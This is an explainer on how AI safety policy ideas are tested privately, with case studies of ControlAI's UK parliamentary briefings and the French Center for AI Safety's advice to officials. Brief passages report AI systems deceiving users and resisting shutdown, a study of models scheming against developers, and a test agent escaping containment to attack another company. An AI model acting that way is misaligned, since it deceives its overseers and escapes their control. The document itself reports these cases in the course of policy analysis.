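# Closed-door briefings, trial balloons and limited circulation of AI policy drafts

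## Ways to test an AI policy idea before the public sees it

AI safety policy covers the laws, standards and programmes through which governments try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, from AI help with cyberattacks to systems that escape human control. Researchers, think tanks, AI companies, campaign groups and civil servants write policy proposals. Some go straight to the public with an open letter or a finished bill. Others say nothing because the idea is unfinished or because they doubt that anyone in government will listen. Many first show the idea to a few people to find out what is wrong with it and who will oppose it.

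There are four main ways to test an AI policy idea early. In a **private briefing**, someone explains a risk or proposal to officials, lawmakers or their staff at a meeting closed to the press and public. **Limited circulation** means sending an unpublished draft to a few selected people, usually staff in government or legislative offices. At a meeting under the **Chatham House Rule**, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. A **trial balloon** is a proposal that someone makes known, often through the press, to see how people react before deciding whether to commit to it. The public sees the proposal but usually can't tell who wants it or how strongly.

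A discussion draft is the text of a possible bill that lawmakers share or publish for comment before formally introducing it. A leak happens when someone discloses a confidential text or discussion without authorization, and any private test can end in one.

### The fear of going public too early

The usual argument against an early campaign is the risk of discrediting exposure, meaning publicity that makes an idea easier to dismiss because it comes too early, in a poor form or from the wrong sponsor. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) applies this argument to AI at length. Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, reviewed the two years of lobbying after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and concluded that safety advocates had probably used up too much credibility by pushing for rules too soon.

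Outdated warnings were part of the problem. Advocates had to describe vivid dangers to justify strict rules on technology that did not yet exist. They hedged carefully, but officials remembered the dangers without the caveats. Leicht's example is AI helping people develop pathogens. Some decision-makers came away more alarmed than the evidence justified, and when later evidence suggested that the models of the day posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had relied on that fear lost credibility. Leicht blames hurried meetings as well as press coverage, so briefing officials in private does not solve the problem.

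Another problem is that a new reporting duty creates paperwork immediately, while its benefit is preventing a disaster years later. Supporters therefore have very little evidence to offer against critics' concrete complaints.

Partisanship and existing opponents also matter. *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, which Leicht wrote after the 2025 Paris AI summit, described how American policymakers had come to see AI safety as a Biden-era cause and were quick to ask whether a proposal was just what the other side had wanted last year. Renaming the same agenda does little to change that reaction. Experts also lose their standing as neutral advisers, because an aide can quickly look up which side they took on SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill on advanced AI. The bill's opponents now know each other and can regroup faster next time.

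Leicht admits that the argument assumes AI risks will grow smoothly enough for visible warning events to arrive before a catastrophe. Someone who expected a sudden jump, or thought 2023 offered the only chance, should have pushed harder.

In *tlevin's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tlevin suggested that radical demands can make a whole camp look unreasonable to busy policymakers, who judge quickly by signs of credibility and consensus. tlevin knew of little systematic evidence either way. One commenter was doubtful, having asked some 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and reported that nobody mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand that a proposal needs one committee's approval and another person's budget. The poll was informal, and officials may be too polite to tell an advocate that advocates sound extreme. tlevin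 replied that radical requests usually need complicated procedure too. Creating an agency to license the training of AI models, for example, is more complicated than amending an existing law. On either view, an advocate benefits from trying the pitch early on someone who knows the procedure.

The same commenter pointed out that opponents of regulation have every reason to call almost any rule extreme. The advocate will therefore face some ridicule however long they wait, and keeping the proposal private can at best give them time to prepare it better.

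### What silence costs

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect rapid international progress on AI only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore, most likely after a crisis. They point to the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. They think crises often lead to new governance, but its quality depends heavily on what people have prepared beforehand.

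In the paper's recommendations, Chatham House gives an example of good preparation. A US-led group had fully drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to phase down gases called hydrofluorocarbons. The text was ready, and had been read and criticized, years before governments backed it at Kigali in 2016, so they could then move relatively quickly. Countries also held informal discussions alongside the formal negotiation, where they could explore ideas without speaking from official positions.

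Officials looking for a plan in a crisis will not know about an AI proposal that was never circulated. If they do find it, nobody will have told its author, for example, that the agency meant to run it lacks the staff. The opportunity to act may also be short. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a forum post by the head of a think tank, describes a brief period of attention that began with Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, while policymakers were, in the author's view, still worrying about the wrong risks.

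### Softening up

The best-known account of how a policy idea becomes ready is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon's study of the US federal government. Kingdon described a community of specialists (researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics, interest-group analysts) whose ideas circulate in a "policy primeval soup". People suggest an idea, draft a proposal, amend it when others react and circulate it again. Some ideas combine, and most fade. Kingdon called this process "softening up" and thought it often took years.

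Testing an AI policy idea early matters because governments may be ready to act on it only briefly. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains Kingdon's theory that major policy change requires three separate streams to meet. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one issue to another, often after a striking event. In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop solutions, often before anyone in power is interested. In the politics stream, policymakers gain the motive and opportunity to act, for example through a change of government, a shift in the national mood or a new majority. The streams meet during a policy window, a short period in which people care about a problem, a workable solution exists and policymakers want to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone can use them, so successful advocates, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around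 government with their solutions at hand".

Kingdon listed several tests that a policy idea must pass to survive. It must be technically feasible, fit the values of specialists, have a tolerable cost, be acceptable to the public or an important part of it, and have a reasonable chance with elected politicians. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists, so an advocate who hides the solution until people care about the problem may wait a long time.

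Kingdon describes softening up as a largely public process, of which private testing is one part. His list of methods includes lunches and circulated papers, but also published articles, hearings, testimony and bills. His account fits some countries better than others. Policy & Politics' *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), a summary of research by Paul Cairney, notes that advocates in US federal politics must soften up a solution over a long time, while those in smaller jurisdictions or other countries can more often import a ready-made one. Scholars applied the theory to Britain at least 53 times between 2000 and 2014, although it seems at first an awkward fit for a country where a single party can dominate Parliament. The theory's language is flexible enough to use in different countries, but Cairney and Zahariadis worry that this flexibility also makes its causal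 claims hard to pin down.

### One proposal, four routes

Suppose a small think tank wants its country to start requiring developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. An incident might be a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or acting outside its test environment. One reason for the rule is that, as Chatham House observes, private companies control most of the information about how AI systems fail.

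The think tank starts with a private briefing, in which its director spends half an hour with a lawmaker's adviser. The adviser probably cannot judge the technical claims, and nobody else in the room can challenge them. But the adviser can raise political objections, such as that the minister has just promised to cut paperwork, that the wrong committee would get the bill, or that no agency has money to read the reports. The adviser may also suggest a better place for the idea, such as the office that already collects reports of data breaches. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends something similar as one option for advocates, which is to develop proposals that reduce AI risk and also serve other political goals, and it stresses doing so "genuinely". The public normally learns nothing, except perhaps that the meeting took place, if the country's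 rules require officials to record it.

Next the think tank writes eight pages of bill text and emails them to a dozen staff in the legislature and the ministry. Readers can now criticize the wording, which they couldn't do in a conversation. They may ask whether "developer" includes a university that adapts someone else's model, whether the 72 hours run from the incident or from its discovery, and whether prosecutors can use a report as evidence. If prosecutors can, company lawyers will advise their clients to report as little as possible. But a text is easy to forward, and a leak may show the public a version that the think tank had already decided to change. People may also mistake a think tank's draft in a ministry's inbox for the ministry's plan.

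In the third route, the think tank invites thirty people to a meeting under the Chatham House Rule: safety staff from several AI companies, a regulator, an insurer and some academics. An engineer can admit things she would be unlikely to say with her name attached, such as that her company already keeps a log of such events or that its public objection to reporting is weaker than it sounds. The group can test whether the duty would work in practice, which the lawmaker's adviser could not do. Outsiders may later read a summary without names, but they cannot tell whether "several participants" objected from experience or from commercial interest.

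A trial balloon normally needs someone in office. An aide tells a newspaper that the government is considering mandatory reporting, and within a day companies, unions, rival parties and the think tank have all responded. They can respond only to the headline, since there is no text. The government finds out who is hostile and how loudly, and can drop the idea without having proposed it, but it doesn't learn whether 72 hours is the right limit. Of the four routes, this one comes closest to discrediting exposure, because it works through publicity. If the reaction is bad, the official can deny the story, while the think tank is left with an idea that the press has already called dead.

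### What the Chatham House Rule permits

Under the current wording of the Chatham House Rule, participants "are free to use the information received", though people often mistake the Rule for a promise of secrecy. Participants may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else who took part. Any group can adopt the Rule for a meeting. Chatham House holds most of its own events on the record, and treats an "off the record" meeting as stricter than one held under the Rule.

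The institute devised the Rule in 1927 and refined it in 1992 and, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Chatham House Rule* in Citizendium, again in 2002. The older text, in Chatham House (2001), also barred participants from saying they had received the information at a meeting of the institute. The current Rule omits that clause, so a guest can now write that experts at a private meeting last week doubted the 72-hour limit.

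The Chatham House Rule lets guests act on what they hear. A company lobbyist who hears a think tank's idea over lunch may organise against it that afternoon, and a journalist may print its substance without names. Organisers may name speakers when they publicise a meeting, but may not publish a list of who attended. In May 2015 Benoît Cœuré, a board member of the European Central Bank, gave a speech under the Rule to an audience that included hedge-fund investors. The bank released the text hours later, and currency, stock and bond markets moved. The Rule did not stop the audience from using what they had heard before the text was public.

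Chatham House can discipline its own members for breaking the Rule, but at other organisations the Rule depends on people feeling morally bound by it. In 2001 the institute said it used the Rule more often for smaller meetings, such as those on work in progress or politically sensitive subjects. It said the benefit was that people could speak as individuals instead of for their employers. But critics of the Bilderberg conference, where politicians and chief executives meet each year under the Rule, say the Rule allows policymakers to make decisions without public accountability.

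### Three questions, and why the answers are hard to get

Real cases of private testing invite the same three questions.

1. Did anyone test the idea, and did it change as a result?
2. Did the idea escape discrediting exposure?
3. Whom did the process shut out or mislead?

The best evidence that a private test improved a proposal is a pair of drafts, one from before a known objection and one from after. A friendly meeting is not enough. Judging whether the test prevented a public controversy requires a guess about what would have happened in public, and a proposal can also stay out of the newspapers because nobody cared about it. Judging whether the test was fair means considering people who never got a hearing, such as the small developers who would have to file the required reports, and participants who did not know who had paid for the advice or whether a draft was official. These aims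 can conflict. A smaller circle makes a leak less likely but leaves fewer people to spot mistakes, and theorists of deliberation disagree about whether closed doors make discussion more honest or merely more comfortable.

Adoption of the policy is a poor measure of a briefing's success. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts policy adoption as successful when government selects an idea from among competing alternatives and formally adopts it. By that standard, a briefing that persuades a think tank to drop a bad idea is a failure, even though it may be very useful. Adoption also has many causes, including luck. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* observes that getting a proposal onto the short list typically takes time and many tactics, so an evaluator can rarely credit a result to one conversation.

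Much of the evidence is never written down. An adviser can get a clause dropped in an informal conversation that nobody minutes, and a lawmaker who changes position has reasons to describe the change as independent judgement. The people who do keep records are often advocates, who need to show funders that their meetings worked. *The current bottleneck*, written by the head of a think tank, is unusually frank about this, calling the author's own position "either a conflict of interest or two years of data" and telling readers to "discount accordingly". Lobbying registers, ministers' published diaries, freedom-of-information releases and occasional leaks provide some outside checks, but they tend to show that a meeting or a draft existed, and much less often what anyone in the room objected to.

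## ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers, 2024 to 2026

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI far more capable than people. In autumn 2024 it had no contacts in the British Parliament. Its staff began briefing lawmakers one at a time on the risk of human extinction from such a system, then asked each to sign a public statement. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed.

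Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, has described the briefings twice, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and then in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez is a campaigner describing their own work, and hopes the accounts will encourage others to do the same. Parliament's records show what the signatories later did in public, but ControlAI is the main source for the meetings themselves.

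### From cold email to signature

An Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza lists the method's five steps: outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action.

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so ControlAI wrote to lawmakers it had never met and kept writing when they didn't answer. García Martínez tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague might also be interested. More lawmakers accepted than expected, probably because they had no other way to learn about AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

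The briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI, who then ask the lawmaker to sign a four-sentence statement. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They add that specialised AI benefits science and public services, while superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", and they ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The statement does not mention a ban, and a Labour MP could sign it without opposing the Labour government, which had made that promise.

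ControlAI wanted public signatures because it was trying to create what García Martínez calls common knowledge. A lawmaker convinced in a private meeting does not know whether any colleague agrees. A published list of names shows who does, and makes it safer for the next person to sign.

### What the advisers say

García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the lawmaker will ask how, and an adviser from a small campaign group lacks the standing to be believed. The adviser instead hands over a 2023 public statement in which AI scientists and company heads called extinction risk a global priority, and explains who some of the signatories are. The signatories include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Lawmakers sometimes remark on a name they know, and then want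 to hear why the people building the technology are worried.

ControlAI's advisers keep their explanation of AI simple enough for a lawmaker to repeat to a constituent. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but developers train an AI system on large amounts of data and cannot fully explain how the result works. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do it. As evidence, the advisers cite a 2024 paper on models that scheme against their developers' intentions, by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. They also bring newspaper articles and a ControlAI and YouGov poll in which 87 per cent of the British public supported making developers prove their systems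 safe before release.

Several objections came up repeatedly. Some lawmakers suspected that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. The advisers reply that independent scientists give the same warning, and that some company employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Others were defeatist because governments cannot even keep videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez sees this as a reason to act before the technology spreads. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, and a staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

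A conversation can bring out assumptions that a leaflet can't, such as the belief about company boards. Lawmakers seldom state these assumptions. They say that the danger "won't happen", and the adviser has to ask why. But a researcher who thinks the Apollo results came from artificial test conditions, for example, could press the advisers much harder than a lawmaker hearing about the results for the first time.

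### Revising the explanation

The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because no colleague had signed yet and the personal risk looked greater. ControlAI had to rework its explanation repeatedly. García Martínez suggests keeping about 80 per cent of a pitch fixed and using the rest to try new arguments or examples. Meetings with staff are the best place to try them, because staff ask more questions than their employers and admit when they don't understand. García Martínez also watched for when a parliamentarian wrote something down.

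After one lawmaker interrupted to ask what a single parliamentarian could do about any of this, García Martínez has tried to mention practical next steps earlier in the conversation. The advisers gave every party the same message, and party affiliation mattered less than García Martínez had expected. A lawmaker's background in computing or earlier work on environmental problems did more to shape a meeting. This is some evidence against Leicht's worry about Washington, that partisanship decides how policymakers hear a warning about AI, though Britain's parties may simply have been less divided on the subject.

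When ControlAI first showed the statement to staff and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez at times believed them, but kept the word because it reflected how leading experts describe the risk. García Martínez now needs far more evidence to change a core message than a minor one, and asks how many people gave the same feedback.

The advisers were wrong about the signatures, so early private feedback can be mistaken even when it is unanimous. ControlAI's private tests improved the order and clarity of its argument, but the group had decided in advance not to revise its central claim. In García Martínez's account, the group treated lawmakers much more as an audience to persuade than as critics who might show that a policy would not work. As supporters came to understand the issue, ControlAI did change the policy it discussed,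 from binding regulation to the stricter option of prohibition.

### Counting the supporters

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of those ControlAI asked signed the statement. By February 2026 the total had reached 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them with staff only. MPs made up 42 per cent, members of the Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. lgonza reports that by 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories, with about three full-time staff on UK parliamentary work. Of these signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

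lgonza gives a conversion rate of about 48.5 per cent, covering only people who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began. Applied to all 160 meetings, that rate would account for about 78 signatures. At least a third of the signatories must therefore have signed without a meeting or before one started. This fits García Martínez's description of how the campaign spread. Growth was steady from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, after which existing supporters introduced colleagues and meetings became easier to get. Constituents also wrote to their MPs through a tool on ControlAI's website, and lgonza estimates that these emails directly produced between five and ten signatures.

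A rate of nearly one in two is impressive for an unknown group with an alarming message, but it covers only lawmakers who had agreed to spend 45 minutes on AI risk. ControlAI began by writing to all lawmakers, according to a summary of its results by its founder, Andrea Miotti (Andrea, 2026). Britain has roughly 1,700 members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures, so about one in ten had a meeting, and those who accepted were probably more open to the message than those who ignored it. Nobody assigned the briefings at random, though researchers have done so in trials on other subjects. García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign, such as the spread of sexualised deepfake images and the visible speed of AI development.

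In February 2026 García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster, but the signatures alone do not show this. Miotti's summary gives more than 110 supporters by January, and the total was 125 in early May. That is about four or five new supporters a month at most, compared with an average of nearly eight over the whole campaign. By early May ControlAI had begun asking its supporters for more than a signature.

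### Debates and a shutdown power

MPs discussed AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. One speaker, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), cited a large cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed the month before, in which AI did nearly all the work. Five days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, argued for regulation in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In January 2026 members of the Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. On 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer went further than the signed statement and urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it.

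On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to update the security rules for essential services and the computer systems they rely on. ControlAI advised on the amendment's text. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The press described the proposal as a "kill switch".

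NC12 would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an emergency. An emergency required three things:

1. Someone or something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network.
2. The use or operation of an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise.
3. The compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

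The minister would have had to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. They could have gone to the High Court if officials stepped in to enforce these duties. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

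NC12 covered an AI system only if someone had made it available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services, a gap that matters for a group worried about loss of control. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was still testing escaped its secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On a plain reading, NC12 would not have covered a similar escape from a British data centre, because the developer had not yet released the system. Operators would have had to prepare data centres used for training, but the minister could not have ordered a shutdown because of a model still in training. Specialist lawyers might have caught this gap if the draft had been circulated to them, but it is much harder to notice in a 45-minute conversation.

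The Commons debated NC12 alongside many other proposals on 16 June 2026. Sobel spoke in the debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a copy of the official record. MPs never voted on NC12. They rejected the three other changes they voted on, by 255 to 77, 258 to 151 and 246 to 162, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They then passed the bill without a vote.

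When the bill reached the Lords in July, the minister described last-resort powers it already contained. According to Westminster Brief, ministers could direct regulators and regulated organisations when an incident threatened national security, for example by telling an organisation to remove an intruder from its network. A Conservative spokesman complained that AI did not appear to feature in the bill at all. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by late August several peers had proposed narrower changes. Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, had joined Baroness Kidron in an amendment testing whether the security rules for digital services cover AI products, though he may well have done so without ControlAI's involvement.

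### Asking for a ban

After moving its supporters from regulation towards prohibition, ControlAI wrote a complete bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose stated purpose is to prevent anyone in the UK from developing superintelligence. The group published the text and invited any parliamentarian to table it through a notice on its UK page. Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law.

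Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and the Commons set the bill's next debate for 13 November. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills of this kind very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

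The government did not reject all regulation. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. ControlAI's supporters had helped keep these questions open, but so had AI security incidents over the summer.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with very few staff. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, and ControlAI says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The witnesses included Miotti and a colleague, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both institutes also campaign on extinction risk. The hearings put the discussion on the public record, but most of the witnesses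 agreed with ControlAI.

In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months, with slightly more than one full-time employee. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. Briefing 18 of 535 members is weak evidence that ControlAI was responsible for the American bill.

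### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's post compares ControlAI's recruitment of UK lawmakers with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They declare this at the start, say that ControlAI commented on a draft, and invite criticism. Their figures for ControlAI come from its own report, its website and its staff. They chose the eight campaigns for variety in method, size and political context, and rated for themselves how demanding and how novel each campaign's request was.

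| Campaign | What people did | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Lawmakers signed a statement on AI risk and regulation | 125 | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | MPs and peers backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | about 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge | MPs backed a referendum on the European Union | 87 | about 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network | MPs joined a group with broad environmental principles | over 130 at its peak | 15 years |
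| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | MPs signed open letters against climate policies | about 50 | about 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Local councillors signed an online pledge | 1,152 | about 2 months |
| Greenpeace | Voters made a climate pledge | 223,737 | about 12 months |
| Results UK | Parliamentarians joined all-party groups | over 375 | 40 years |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | MPs signed a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years |

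Greenpeace was recruiting voters, and a councillor risks less than an MP by signing a pledge on a popular cause. Signing a motion or joining an all-party group also commits a lawmaker to less than backing a bill does. The case for ControlAI is strongest on the novelty of its cause. Most of the others took up causes that already had public support or a long history in Parliament, whereas only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI began.

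The result also depends on who is counted. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of devolved legislatures, whom most of the other campaigns did not count. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, while the People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year. lgonza puts ControlAI's share of all parliamentarians at about 8.9 per cent, ahead of the 6.8 per cent of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. But 125 is 8.9 per cent of about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the two Westminster houses without the devolved legislatures. Counting only the 93 signatories who sit at Westminster gives 6.6 per cent.

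The two campaigns are also closer in efficiency than they first appear. Zero Hour gained about 45 MPs and peers a year with one or two people on parliamentary work, or 22 to 45 each. ControlAI gained about 70 a year at Westminster with three people, or 23 each. Equal efficiency would still be a good result for ControlAI, because it had to introduce an unfamiliar subject and Zero Hour had the help of tens of thousands of registered supporters. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, makes ControlAI's campaign about 20 months long and its pace slower still.

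lgonza goes on to recommend more funding for ControlAI as among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. The comparison cannot support this, since none of the other eight campaigns worked on AI. It is also about signatures, and Friends of the Earth shows how much further a campaign has to go. A climate change bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask began, and became law in 2008. In a similar time ControlAI had obtained debates and an amendment that MPs did not vote on.

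Signing a statement does not oblige an MP to vote for anything. Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers and peers outside the government, which controls most of Parliament's time and can usually rely on its own MPs' votes. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, but technology companies meet ministers hundreds of times a year. Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed in July that success would mean both recognising superintelligence as a security threat and investing seriously in Britain's own AI. A government could make that investment without adopting the ban.

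### The private meeting and the public name

The expert statement of 2023 had been public for more than a year when ControlAI began its briefings, and almost no legislators had signed anything like it. The statement was not aimed mainly at legislators, but the difference suggests that private meetings added something. Lawmakers welcomed the chance to ask what they called "silly questions", which they might not ask at a hearing. The advisers could find out which belief was stopping a particular person and suggest a specific next step. A public letter can't do either, though it works well once people are ready to sign, as the September letter to Burnham did.

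Asking for a signature also gave ControlAI a better measure of success than friendly conversation. García Martínez writes that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. Signing is a bigger commitment, so it is better evidence of what they think.

The signature makes the private briefing partly visible to the public. Constituents can see which of their representatives ControlAI persuaded, read exactly what they signed and ask for an explanation. Opponents can answer the argument. The French Center for AI Safety's private advice to officials produces no comparable list. ControlAI also publishes its draft bill and makes the same demand in newspapers, as Miotti (2026) did in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. García Martínez tells advocates never to use arguments that their listeners couldn't repeat, which makes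 it harder to promise different things to different parties.

The public still cannot see parts of this process. ControlAI's website mentions its involvement in NC12, but Parliament's page for the clause names only the MPs who sponsored it. No public register lists the MPs' meetings with campaigners. About half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters heard the case and did not sign. Their reasons would be at least as useful to anyone judging the policy as the names of those who signed, but ControlAI has published only a few of the objections it heard, without saying who made them or how often.

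## The French Center for AI Safety's private advice to officials

Charbel-Raphael (2026), co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimates in *The invisible side of AI governance* that about 70 per cent of the center's policy work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. Unlike ControlAI, which asks lawmakers to sign a public statement, CeSIA seldom asks the officials it advises to sign one, because people with power generally can't.

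Charbel-Raphael moved from technical safety research to policy two years before writing this, and at first found the private work "alien and slightly distasteful". CeSIA also campaigns in public, and Charbel-Raphael initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international agreement on things AI must never do or be used for.

### Three kinds of meeting

Charbel-Raphael calls the bluntest kind of meeting the "bazooka". The visitor delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official is working on. Newcomers with technical training often do this because they think that time is short and that they may never get another meeting.

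A "useful assistant" finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk, perhaps by sending a short note or introducing someone the official should know. In a typical memo, the assistant tells the official that a measure is safe to support because another official document already uses the same wording. CeSIA uses opinion polls in the same way. When it found that French people supported red lines for AI by nine to one, it could tell advisers that the position carried little political risk.

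Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's real concern. By then the visitor is a trusted advisor, and the official is more likely to take a frank warning seriously.

This patience makes sense if very few people make the decisions. A campaigner who annoys one member of a parliament can improve the pitch and try hundreds of others. In a government, Charbel-Raphael says, perhaps three or four people matter on AI, and they all know one another. A visitor who annoys one of them loses at least a quarter of the audience, and the others may hear about it before their own meetings. A good reputation spreads the same way.

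A small audience also makes it harder to learn how to explain an argument well. ControlAI reworked its explanation over dozens of meetings. An adviser to a few ministers can't try many versions on them, and so has to test the argument elsewhere first. Charbel-Raphael bases his preference on CeSIA's experience, not on a comparison of officials who were approached in different ways.

An adviser who helps officials can also mislead them, so Transformer's condition that a safety proposal must genuinely serve the other goal applies here too. An official who accepts help with a speech on AI and jobs, for example, should be able to find out what else the adviser wants. CeSIA's public campaign makes this fairly easy.

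### Why CeSIA goes to ministries

Charbel-Raphael thinks the right audience for briefings depends on the country. In Britain, the prime minister comes from Parliament and backbenchers can sometimes force the government to act, so briefing MPs makes sense. In France, much of the lawmaking on AI has already happened through the EU's AI Act. The president's office sets the long-term direction, including the character of an international AI summit hosted by France. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does, what France puts on the G7's agenda and whether it supports changes to the AI Act.

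He would therefore rather talk to the two or three people who matter in these offices than try to persuade a whole parliament, though he is "not completely sure" about this. If CeSIA had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to parliamentarians, who can ask questions in committee, sign open letters and give ministers political cover.

His case is stronger internationally, because there is no world parliament and government officials do most of the negotiating at the G7, the UN Security Council and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that develops common policy standards. Laws also depend on officials after they are passed. The AI Act will achieve little unless the European Commission's AI Office carries it out well and a commissioner is willing to fine large companies. Some risks also fall outside the Act. He says it did not apply when Anthropic limited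 its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations in 2026, because the company had not yet put the model on the EU market.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models exist partly because the European Parliament insisted on them, as Charbel-Raphael himself says, so French officials can concentrate on carrying them out. In a country without such a law, advocates might need to work with lawmakers first.

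### A new question for AI companies

CeSIA's most concrete example comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative launched in 2023 that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs a questionnaire through which companies report publicly on how they follow the code. Charbel-Raphael says that CeSIA, while working on the questions, made sure they would also cover whistleblower protection and thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless the company does enough to reduce it.

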